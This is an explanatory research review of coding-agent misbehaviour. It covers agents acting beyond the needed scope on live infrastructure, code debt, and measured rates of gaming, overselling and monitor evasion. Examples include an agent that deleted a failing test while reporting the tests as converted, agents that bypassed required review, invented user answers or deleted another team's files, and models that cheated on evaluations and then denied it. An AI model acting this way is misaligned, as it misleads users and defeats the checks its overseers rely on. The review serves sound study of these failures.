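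Across five combinations of harness and model, agents acted on the wrong target or went further than necessary in 27.0 to 46.3 percent of all runs. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 55.8 to 67.8 percent, because it excludes runs in which the agent did nothing.

Agents exceeded the necessary scope most often on live infrastructure. They did so in 59.8 percent of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2 percent on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring tasks, compared with 14.4 to 37.6 percent on other kinds of work. Ji and colleagues caution that the 77.2 percent figure is based on few tasks. Settings that control traffic or alerts are often shared, so a change meant for one service can affect others.

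The amount of damage a mistake could cause had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They went ahead in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0 percent when it could spread through a production system. Whether they asked a question first depended mainly on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3 percent of runs with one harness and 44.5 percent with another, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7 percent. The harness also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 percent of runs in Codex but only 10.5 percent in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as an explicit action.

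An agent that changes the wrong server after a vague request is more likely guessing than gaming a check. In this experiment, how precisely the request identified the target made the largest difference. Among runs in which the agent acted, it touched the wrong target 75.1 percent of the time when the request was vaguest about what to change, and 9.6 percent when the request named the exact target.

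## Do shortcuts make later maintenance harder?

A poor repair to a live system may fail at the next restart, but badly built code can run for years and cause trouble only when somebody has to change it. In two experiments, agents did the same task starting from either an agent's code or human developers' code. They usually did worse when they built on the agent's code, though researchers disagree about why.

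*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) argues that agents' code is harder to build on even when it passes its tests. Its example is an invented web application in which every database request must go through a single module. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue, and the agent puts a database query directly into another part of the program. The catalogue loads faster and the tests pass, but a developer who later changes the database module could easily overlook that query. The paper has no data on how often this happens.

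The other view is that most of the damage consists of inherited test failures, where the agent had already broken something when it handed over its work. Pan and colleagues distinguish these failures from code debt and point out that the two need different remedies. Rerunning the old tests after every change would catch many inherited failures but would not reveal code debt like the stray query.

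### Programs that agents extend repeatedly

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents write programs from scratch and then extend them as the requirements grow. It contains 36 problems with 3 to 8 stages each, for a total of 196 stages. One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. Later stages add other programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic corrections, so an agent that built its first version around Python alone has to rework much of it. At each stage, the agent starts a new session with only its earlier code and the new requirements, and it never sees the tests.

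The researchers tracked two measures of code quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing. Structural erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. It relies on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which goes up by one with each simple "if". Every function has a mass:

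mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the ten small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 50 percent. If an agent adds the next feature to the large function, raising its complexity to 30 and its length to 144 lines, erosion rises to 64 percent. If it writes two more functions like the small ones instead, erosion falls to 45 percent.

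Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, partly because it repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

The programs also worked less well at later stages. The share of solutions that passed the core tests, which cover behaviour stated in the requirements, fell from 64.6 percent at the first stage to 35.5 percent at the last. No agent passed every test at every stage of any problem. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8 percent of stages.

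The evidence that the decay caused the failures is weak. Later stages may just be harder, and the researchers did not run them from clean code for comparison. Erosion at one stage had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.018). Its correlation with the cost of the next stage was slightly stronger (0.167), but program length predicted both the pass rate (−0.212) and the cost (0.502) better.

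When Orlanski and colleagues told three GPT models to avoid wasteful and overcomplicated code, average erosion fell by 34 to 58 percent, but the share of stages that passed the core tests also fell, by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points. This too suggests that erosion is not a major cause of later failures, although the extra instructions may have distracted the models from the task and hidden a benefit of cleaner code.

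The agents' code looks worse than human code on both measures. Average erosion was 68 percent for the agents' code and 34 percent for the human code in 473 open-source Python projects, and average verbosity was 44 percent for the agents' code and 19 percent for the human code. Some of the 137 verbosity patterns came from wasteful code that agents had written, which may bias that comparison against the agents. Verbosity also rose over time in 68 percent of the human projects with enough history to measure, not far below the agents' 75.5 percent. Reviewers routinely remove redundant code from agents' changes, but this doesn't show how much harder that code would have made later work.

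### What stays in real projects

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,299 public GitHub projects. Each commit carried an explicit mark of one of five assistants: GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. The researchers ran automatic code checkers on the affected files just before and after each commit. They attributed a problem to the commit only if it was new and was on a line the commit had changed.

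The researchers found 484,366 new problems. Of these, 89.3 percent were code smells, patterns that make code harder to understand or change without necessarily breaking it. The most common was code that catches every kind of error, which can hide a real fault from whoever investigates it later. Another 6.0 percent were correctness problems and 4.7 percent were security problems. In one correctness problem, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant in a test script for Intel's camera software but never defined the constant. The script failed when it reached that line, and a maintainer added the definition about three weeks later.

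The researchers then looked for 464,900 of the problems in the latest version of each project and found 22.7 percent still there. The rate varied little with age, from 22.8 percent for problems more than nine months old to 21.3 percent for those less than three months old. This may be because developers fix most problems soon or not at all, but the older problems also came from different commits and possibly different tools.

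The study has no matched set of human commits to compare these figures with. Liu and colleagues explain that developers often use AI without leaving a trace, so the researchers could not be sure which commits were purely human. Earlier research they cite found that smells in human code can also last a long time. It is therefore unclear whether the assistants left more or fewer problems than people would have. The assistants removed slightly more smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed.

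The counts are approximate. When two of the researchers checked 99 reported problems by hand, 85.9 percent were real. The overall figures imply that 9.1 percent of commits introduced a problem, but the rates for individual assistants range from 17.4 to 29.1 percent, so the two cannot describe the same set of commits. The study also did not measure whether the code smells that remained slowed anyone down or caused later changes to fail, so their effect on maintenance is only a possibility.

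### The same task from two starting points

Pan and colleagues directly measured the effect on later work. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. An agent does the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code it left after its earlier tasks. The request and hidden tests are the same both times, so a consistent difference in success should come from the starting code. They also replayed the developers' changes to confirm that each later change left the earlier tests passing, except for a few tests that it deliberately made obsolete.

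The experiment covered five coding systems, each with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and produced 1,996 pairs of later tasks. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95 percent confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse in that condition. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because on the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the results differed by 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

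The loss grew to 14.0 points when tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. The table divides the pairs by the condition of the agent's own code before the new task. The middle columns show how often the new task succeeded with all earlier tests still passing. The last column shows how often the new task succeeded regardless of the earlier tests.

| Agent's own starting code | Pairs | From developers' code (%) | From agent's own code (%) | Difference (points) | Difference on new task alone (points) |
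|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6 | 19.6 | −14.0 | −5.6 |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7 | 1.9 | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3 | 56.6 | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes them, and the new task is not already done | 619 | 54.3 | 57.0 | +2.7 | −1.1 |

About two-thirds of the agents' starting points already failed earlier tests, and almost none of the runs from them ended with every test passing. This is partly because success required the agent to repair a fault that nobody had mentioned, checked by tests it could not see. But the success rate on the new task itself was also 7.6 points lower from these starting points, so the inherited faults interfered with other work.

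The line-splitting failure mentioned earlier shows how that can happen. In the first task on unidiff, a project that reads patches (text files that list changes to code), Claude Code running DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add a function that reads a patch from a string of text instead of a file. The human developers had wrapped the string so that the program could read it like an open file, which keeps the invisible character at the end of each line. The agent split the string into lines without those characters, so the lines no longer matched what a file would have supplied, and the hidden tests failed.

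The second task was to make the program's main patch reader also accept strings. The agent reused the developers' wrapper when it built on their code, but when it built on its own, it copied the line-splitting method, so both the old function and the new feature were wrong. The agent had treated existing code as a guide to the project's conventions, which is usually sensible.

The disadvantage disappeared when the agent's code passed all the earlier tests and had not already completed the next task. In those cases, the success rate was 2.7 points higher when starting from the agent's code than from the developers' code, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents' debt consists mainly of inherited test failures, not code that is harder to maintain.

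This is good evidence against a large effect of code debt on these tasks, but a small one is still possible. The interval excludes a disadvantage of more than half a point only when earlier tests must also pass. For the new task alone, the difference was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6. The sequences in which agents kept all earlier tests passing were also easier. When agents started from the developers' code, they succeeded on 54.3 percent of the tasks in those sequences, compared with 23.7 percent of the others. Poor structure might matter more on harder tasks, where agents rarely produce a sound change to build on.

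The two-thirds figure does not mean that two-thirds of agents took a shortcut. In 28 percent of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change on the preceding task, so the feature was missing. In another 38 percent, the program ran but gave wrong results. A further 26 percent involved missing or mismatched names, some of which may reflect tests written around the developers' own interfaces. Naming does not explain the loss on the new task, which was still 4.4 points when the inherited failures consisted only of wrong results.

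The benchmark also carried every change into the next task, even changes that failed badly. In a project with these tests, continuous integration would have blocked many of them. The result is therefore most relevant to projects whose tests miss the broken behaviour, and the gap between visible and held-out tests suggests that tests can easily miss it.

### Code that passes and still causes trouble

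Pan and colleagues also describe a failure that began with a change that passed its tests. An agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which had dropped a name that the library used. The developers redefined the old name once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only where the task required. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. On the third task, 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version because code that the developers added later still used the old name, which was no longer defined.

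This resembles code debt in that a narrow fix met the immediate need and failed when the project grew, but the developers had written the later code for a file where the old name still worked. Someone adding that code to the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing name the first time they ran it.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for code debt in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* They removed the contents of certain functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept only the rewritten versions that passed the existing tests and had not already solved the next task. An agent then did the next task twice, once starting from the rewritten code and once from the human original. Neither starting point failed any existing test, so this design excludes the inherited test failures that dominated SWE-Maintain.

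Agents still did worse on the rewritten code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest loss was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Across the 406 tasks on which all four models could be compared, the average loss was about 5.5 points. It was 8.2 points for refactoring (reorganising existing code) and 4.1 points for bug fixes.

Changes to how the code checked its input or handled errors helped predict which tasks would go worse after the agent's rewrite, while the usual measures of the rewritten code's complexity and length did not. For example, the human version might stop with an error when a value was missing, while the agent's version substituted an empty value and continued. Among tasks where the two starting points led to different results, the odds that only the human code led to success were 1.83 times as high when the agent had made such a change. A language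 model examined cases with these changes and could connect the change to the failing test only 20.6 percent of the time, so most of the failures remain unexplained.

These changes are closer to inherited failures than to untidy code, because the agent had altered what the program did in a way that no existing test covered. If that is the main cause, the two experiments disagree less than they seem to. In both, later success depended more on whether the earlier change had preserved the program's behaviour than on how complicated the code looked. Pan and colleagues likewise tested six properties of the agent's earlier change, including its size and complexity, and found that none clearly predicted when it would hinder the next task, although they had only 36 such cases.

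There is still a gap between a loss of about 5.5 points and one of about 1 point. Task size may explain some of it. In SWE-bench Pro, which supplied most of the tasks that Patel and colleagues compared, the second change touched about five files on average, while the typical change in SWE-Maintain touched one file and 17 lines. The models were also older, and included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. They may also have seen the public fixes for these benchmark tasks in training. A remembered fix would fit the human code better than it would fit the agent's rewritten version, so the agent's code would look harder to maintain than it is.

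In both experiments, the next maintainer was an agent. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested people instead. Some of the 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. Others then extended the resulting code without AI. The second group took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not the first developer had used an assistant. This counts against the idea that any AI involvement makes code harder to maintain. But it is weak evidence about code that an agent wrote and nobody read, because the experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and each first developer could correct the assistant's suggestions while working.

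### Longer histories

Three tasks may be too few to reveal the effects of code debt. If each untidy change lowered later success by half a point, the loss would be hard to detect after three tasks but would reach 10 points after 20 changes. In SWE-Maintain, the loss on new tasks grew from 4.0 points at the second task to 7.2 at the third, but inherited failures could explain the increase. The small size of the projects may also hide the effects of code debt. Half had fewer than about 1,750 lines, so an agent could read all of the code before each task, which is impossible in a large system.

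*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) followed agents for longer. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python project and aims at a later one, on average 233 days and 71 commits ahead. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent edits the code to meet them. The researchers counted regressions, which are changes that make a previously passing test fail.

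Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression, and only two Claude Opus models completed more than half. A fairly low error rate can produce such a result, because a model with a 7 percent chance of breaking something in each round would get through 20 rounds without a regression only 23 percent of the time. The rules prohibited both agents from running tests, so an agent that checks its own work would probably do better.

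The study found only slight evidence that regressions grew worse over time. They became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, but for 11 of the 20, each regression tended to break a smaller share of the tests. Chen and colleagues suggest that models complete the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones. That would make regressions more frequent even if the code had not become harder to change. The study has no runs that start from the developers' code to test this.

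Its findings on code quality are mixed too. All 20 models scored below the human developers on a standard maintainability index, but 15 scored above them on conventions such as naming and line length. The agents also changed fewer lines than the developers, whereas the programs in *SlopCodeBench* became increasingly wordy. An agent can make only the smallest necessary change to someone else's project and still produce a bloated program when it keeps adding to its own.

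The longest follow-up with a human comparison is *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), which used months of data to compare 806 GitHub projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month after adopting Cursor, projects added three to five times as many lines of code as expected without it, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from code checkers rose by 30 percent and code complexity by 41 percent, and these increases persisted. In a further statistical analysis, projects that had accumulated more warnings and complexity tended to develop more slowly afterwards.

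This is the best field evidence that such debt slows later development, and it fits the idea of gradual decay. But He and colleagues measured speed by commits and added lines, which can fall because a team has finished a burst of new features. Most of the projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when its agents were much weaker than current ones. Warnings can point to real bugs as well as untidy code, so the slowdown could come from either code debt or behaviour that was already broken.

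## How often does this happen, and does it differ between models?

The cost of bad work to later developers depends partly on how often agents hand it over, and published rates of gaming run from 0 to 100 percent. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers measured. An agent can game a check only if it has an opportunity, such as a faulty test, a leaked answer or a review it can skip. The rate in real work is therefore a product:

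rate in real work = share of sessions with an opportunity × share of opportunities taken

Suppose 5 percent of a company's sessions give its agent an opportunity to game the specification, and the agent takes one in five of those opportunities. The agent then games 1 percent of all sessions. A test designed to elicit gaming offers an opportunity in every run, so it would give a rate of 20 percent for the same agent. The average of the two rates, 10.5 percent, measures neither how often the agent games when it has the opportunity nor how often it games across the company's sessions.

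Ordinary benchmarks contain opportunities for specification gaming by accident. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved 63 percent of its successful solutions, but this figure depended on how many fixes the model could access. Developers can use such a rate mainly to judge how far to trust the benchmark's scores.

A temptation planted in a test may be stronger or weaker than a real one, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Multiplying the rate of gaming in such a test by a guess at how often opportunities arise in real use therefore doesn't reliably show how often gaming happens there.

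### What happened in 8,600 real sessions

The most direct evidence about real work comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), an August 2026 analysis of about 8,600 coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset of real sessions with coding agents, and the rest came from Transluce's own work. The researchers looked for two behaviours, both inspired by Greenblatt's idea of apparent-success-seeking.

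They call the first overselling, meaning that the agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the transcript supports. The agent doesn't have to have lied on purpose, but it must have been able to report accurately. An agent that never ran the tests can avoid overselling by saying so, but "Let me know if you hit issues" is not enough.

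The second is monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens or bypasses a check on its own work without the user's permission. Skipping a required check counts even if the agent says so openly or the check was raising false alarms, but correcting a test that is wrong doesn't. This category is broader than specification gaming, since an agent that openly skips a broken check may be trying to do what the user wanted.

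The researchers classed a case as severe if it was either flagrant or consequential. Flagrant cases were blatant and persistent, or contained evidence of malicious intent. Consequential cases included unreviewed code going live and destructive actions that are hard to reverse. In one flagrant case, the tool an agent used to question its user returned 16 empty replies, and the agent invented an answer each time and saved them all as the user's decisions. Little harm followed, because the user noticed and the agent's file was reverted. Another agent listed a menu link as verified although it could not open the page. This was overselling but not severe, because the agent had written and deployed the link and the user could easily check it.

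A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged the transcripts. Claude Fable drafted the judge's instructions from a description of each behaviour and some annotated transcripts, and the researchers edited the draft by hand. They tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, inspected cases that the judge had called severe and compared its verdicts with their own labels for a small set of transcripts. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict and decide whether to overturn it, then used the disagreements to revise the instructions again.

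| Behaviour | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

These rates amount to about 86 and 95 sessions in SWE-chat. In Transluce's work, they amount to two to five sessions with severe overselling and at most one with severe monitor evasion. The two sets of sessions came from different people doing different work, possibly under different rules, and any of these differences could explain the gap. If sessions are independent, a developer who runs 50 of them has about a 60 percent chance of at least one severe case of overselling at the SWE-chat rate and about a 5 percent chance at Transluce's.

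However, a single user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat, so the sessions were not really independent. Excluding that user would lower the rate from 1.9 percent to about 1 percent, unless the user also supplied a large share of the sessions. Zhang suggests that this user's sessions may stand out because they contained explicit rules for code review. Many other sessions had no required review to evade, so the 1.9 percent rate understates how often agents evaded review when it was required.

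The judge probably missed some cases. It called a case severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, and it had difficulty with omissions, such as an agent declaring a change ready without starting the required review. Some of the cases it found may not have harmed the user. One agent repeatedly merged changes past the project's protections, and its user simply asked for more changes, perhaps because skipping the process was convenient.

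The choice of judge could also matter, as it did in *Incident-Arena*. A severe rate of 1.8 percent could plausibly halve or double with a different judge.

### The deleted test

One agent in the Transluce study was removing a program's autosave feature. It also had to convert the program's integration tests, which check that different parts work together, to manual saving. One test kept failing, so the agent deleted it. In its reasoning, the agent noted the deletion but added that "most of the core functionality remains intact". In its summary for the user, it marked the integration tests as converted and listed 16 conversions in the file that had contained the deleted test.

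The judge is instructed to first identify what the agent claimed, which here was that it had converted the tests. The judge then looks for evidence in the transcript, where the agent's own reasoning contradicts the claim. Next, the judge checks whether an accurate report would have been easy. One sentence would have been enough: "I deleted one test that I could not convert." Finally, the judge considers whether the summary would mislead a reasonable user, who in this case would think the whole set of tests was still in place.

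The agent knew about the deletion, so this was not an honest mistake about what it had done. Deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code also fits the definition of monitor evasion, unless the user had approved it.

The harm may appear much later. Judging by its name, the deleted test checked whether a user could resume work from the current branch (a separate line of development). If that function is broken, or breaks next year, the remaining tests may all still pass. A reviewer reading the list of 16 converted tests would notice the deletion only if they remembered that there had been another test.

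### Why these sessions cannot rank the models

Zhang breaks the results down by model but warns against comparing them, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Suppose two models behave identically, and each evades review in 4 percent of the sessions that require one. If 75 percent of the first model's sessions require a review and 25 percent of the second's do, their overall rates are 3 percent and 1 percent. The first model would look three times as bad because its users asked for reviews more often.

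Developers may also give their hardest jobs to the model they consider strongest, which gives that model more chances to fail and to hide the failure. A fair comparison would require giving every model the same tasks, starting point and rules.

### Twenty models on the same scenarios

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares 20 models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company designed the scenarios itself and keeps them private so that they stay out of training data.

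*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent asked to free space in a shared store of software components deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. Like the agent that clears an alarm by deleting an online shop's orders, it did what the request literally said and left someone else to deal with the loss.

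The table shows a selection of the results.

| Model | Runs with cheating, average of 25 scenarios (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

Models clearly differ on these scenarios. Small differences mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but uncertainty of that size cannot explain the gap between 4.1 and 62.8 percent. Models from the same developer also differ a lot. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 10 points below Claude Opus 5.

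An average over scenarios can hide a concentrated weakness. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0 percent, almost the same as Claude Fable 5.2. A customer whose work resembled that one scenario would see the model cheat every time. But Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to reach 62.8 percent. Faisal notes that Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so customers can look for the one closest to their own work.

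The definition of cheating also covers more than gaming a score. An agent that deletes another team's files may have overstepped its authority without trying to raise its score, so two models with the same cheating rate could need different safeguards. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but outsiders cannot inspect the private scenarios to judge whether they are fair.

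### How far the ranking carries over

Other tests rank the models differently. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reversed order between the experiments by Ozer and colleagues and those by Hu and colleagues. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural opportunities to skip a verification step or tamper with the evaluation. The rates at which models took these opportunities ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for a DeepSeek-R1 model, a much narrower range than Gray Swan's. Gray Swan tested different models on different tasks, so the two ranges do not show whether models have become more or less honest.

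The wording of a task can matter as much as the choice of model. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra was told that the test measured its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess program available on the machine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed doing so in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning. In all five new runs, Astra read the definition and did not use the program.

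The fall from 20 out of 20 to 0 out of 5 is very unlikely to be chance, even though the second figure comes from only five runs. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. That argument explains why the model used the program better than it explains why the model didn't mention it. A single prompt can produce a rate of 100 percent in one model even though a closely related model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tracker.

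There is also no simple trend with capability. According to Rogero, Cursor found that more capable models generally gamed more, except for GPT models, and *ImpossibleBench* found the same trend, except for Claude models. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite trend in *SpecBench*, but their measure also counts ordinary bugs, which stronger models make less often.

### Cheating that nobody set out to provoke

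Evaluators also find gaming in tests designed only to measure skill. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search the logs of its own agent evaluations and found several cases in which agents had obtained existing solutions or gamed the grader. These cases show that ordinary benchmark scores can be wrong, but not how often gaming occurs.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of an evaluation or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute did not prompt any model to cheat. It used a language model as a monitor to review each agent's reasoning and actions, and checked the monitor against cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor may still miss cases, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

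*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. This does not show how often each model cheated. The denials matter more to a user, because asking the agent whether it cheated would often have produced a false answer.

Rates from skill tests can also be very high. Rogero cites a METR report that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the tasks in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a set of software tasks. As with the early versions of *Incident-Arena*, the high rate may be due as much to the unfinished environment as to the model.

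In the most serious known case, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August 2026 investigation found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, a goal they pursued far beyond their task.

### Complaints and incident lists

Collections of incidents contain many more cases from everyday use, but they don't record the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. It labelled 1,566 as overeagerness, 622 as destructive actions, 217 as reward hacking and 45 as tampering with tests. Reward hacking therefore accounts for 6.0 percent of the complaints, but the percentage of sessions it affects is unknown. Nobody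 has verified the complaints.

Such a collection probably undercounts the behaviour that is hardest to see. Developers notice at once when their files vanish and may report it, but they may never learn that a passing test suite is missing a test. The sevenfold difference between overeagerness and reward hacking could therefore reflect what people notice as much as what agents do.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has a similar limitation, because METR selected the cases and left out some of the cheating attempts from its own evaluations. In 25 of the incidents, an agent both overreached and deceived, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the list effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But an agent that erased the evidence would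 have been much less likely to appear in the list.

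## Why do agents do it?

Different causes of gaming call for different remedies. An agent asked to make a slow sales report load in under two seconds might display a saved copy of yesterday's figures. The page would pass the speed check, but the sales team would be working from old numbers. Researchers have proposed four kinds of explanation for this behaviour.

| Explanation | Why the agent showed old figures | What the explanation predicts |
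|---|---|---|
| Training rewards passing checks | Similar shortcuts passed the checks in training | Gaming rises with such training and falls when the reward changes |
| A general drive to appear successful | The agent tends to produce work that looks finished | Gaming and overselling also occur without an automatic check, especially in work that is hard to check |
| Missing skill or awareness | It couldn't speed up the real report, or didn't notice that the figures were old | More capable models do it less, and agents often can't name the problem |
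| A request that leaves too much unsaid | Nobody said that the figures had to be current | One more sentence in the request usually prevents it |

More than one explanation can apply to the same case. For example, training could produce a drive to appear successful, and an agent that lacks the skill to solve the task honestly has more reason to take a shortcut.

### How training reinforces a shortcut

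Reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks needs many problems that a program can grade. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen language models, describes how it makes them from pull requests on GitHub. It separates the developers' fix from the tests that came with it and restores the project to its state before the fix. The tests must fail on the broken project and pass on the repaired one. A common form of training then repeats three steps:

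1. The model reads the description of the bug and makes several separate attempts to fix it.
2. A program runs the tests on the code from each attempt and scores it, for example 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. As in the security training described earlier, the training software favours attempts that score above the group's average, making their actions more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

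The score doesn't depend on how an attempt passed. Suppose that in eight attempts at a hard bug, six fail, one fixes the bug and one copies the developers' fix. The average score is 0.25, so both passing attempts score 0.75 above it, and training reinforces the copying as strongly as the real fix. If the only pass is the copied fix, it scores 0.875 above the average, and training reinforces only the copying. If all eight attempts pass, none scores above the average, so training reinforces none of them.

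Shortcuts therefore help most on tasks that the model can rarely solve honestly. This could explain why Gui found attempts to look up the answer mainly on the hardest problems, though agents may also look up answers to these problems because their own work has stalled.

Some training tasks are hard only because they are badly made. The Qwen Team found task descriptions only a few words long, descriptions that relied on private discussions, and tests of functions unrelated to the request. Such flawed tasks were much more common among tasks the model never solved. An agent that does exactly what a flawed task asks may fail, so training on it can reward guessing what the tests check. When the team removed tasks that an AI judge had marked as unclear or mismatched, the trained model did better on two of three benchmarks and about the same on the third.

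The team also compared pass rates for different shortcuts. About 60 percent of a Qwen model's attempts at the training tasks passed, compared with 72 percent of those that retrieved an existing solution and 52 percent of those that fitted the code to visible tests. Training on the test results alone would therefore tend to reinforce retrieval and discourage fitting to the tests. However, the shortcuts may not have caused these differences, because agents may fit their code to the tests mainly on tasks they are already failing.

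### Do models game more after this training?

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one, an agent had to complete several written tasks, but one of the task files was empty. The agent gamed the task if it invented an answer that passed a loose format check without reporting that the file was empty. In another, an agent could reach its sales quota only by recording an invalid sale.

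In every pair, the later model gamed 32 to 170 percent more than the earlier one. The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. If a model had gamed 10 percent of its tasks, these increases would raise its rate to about 40 percent in coding and 14 percent elsewhere. All of the models had trained on maths and coding problems, so the larger rise in coding fits the idea that they learned to game from the checks used in training. The smaller rise elsewhere suggests that some of the tendency spread beyond those checks.

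Some of the earlier models may have gamed less only because they could not get far enough in the more complicated settings. Reinforcement learning also taught most of the later models to reason at length before acting, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell whether the models had learned to exploit checks or whether this reasoning led them to do so.

The OLMo pair helps a little with this problem. The earlier model had already learned to reason at length from written examples, and further training raised its gaming by 32 percent, the smallest rise of the four pairs. Reasoning style may therefore explain part, but probably not all, of the larger rises in the other pairs. However, the written examples came from two models trained with reinforcement learning, so the earlier model may have picked up some gaming from them.

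Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. R1-Zero gamed 13.9 percent of its tasks (95 percent confidence interval 10.0 to 18.5), and V3 gamed 0.6 percent (0.1 to 2.6). The gap was similar in all four families of tasks.

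Thaman treats this as an association, because the two models differ in all of their later training. R1-Zero may have learned to game through reinforcement learning, or V3 may have learned not to from the examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never gamed the standard tasks, although Thaman lists reinforcement learning as part of their training too. Apparently, other training can offset any tendency to game that reinforcement learning creates.

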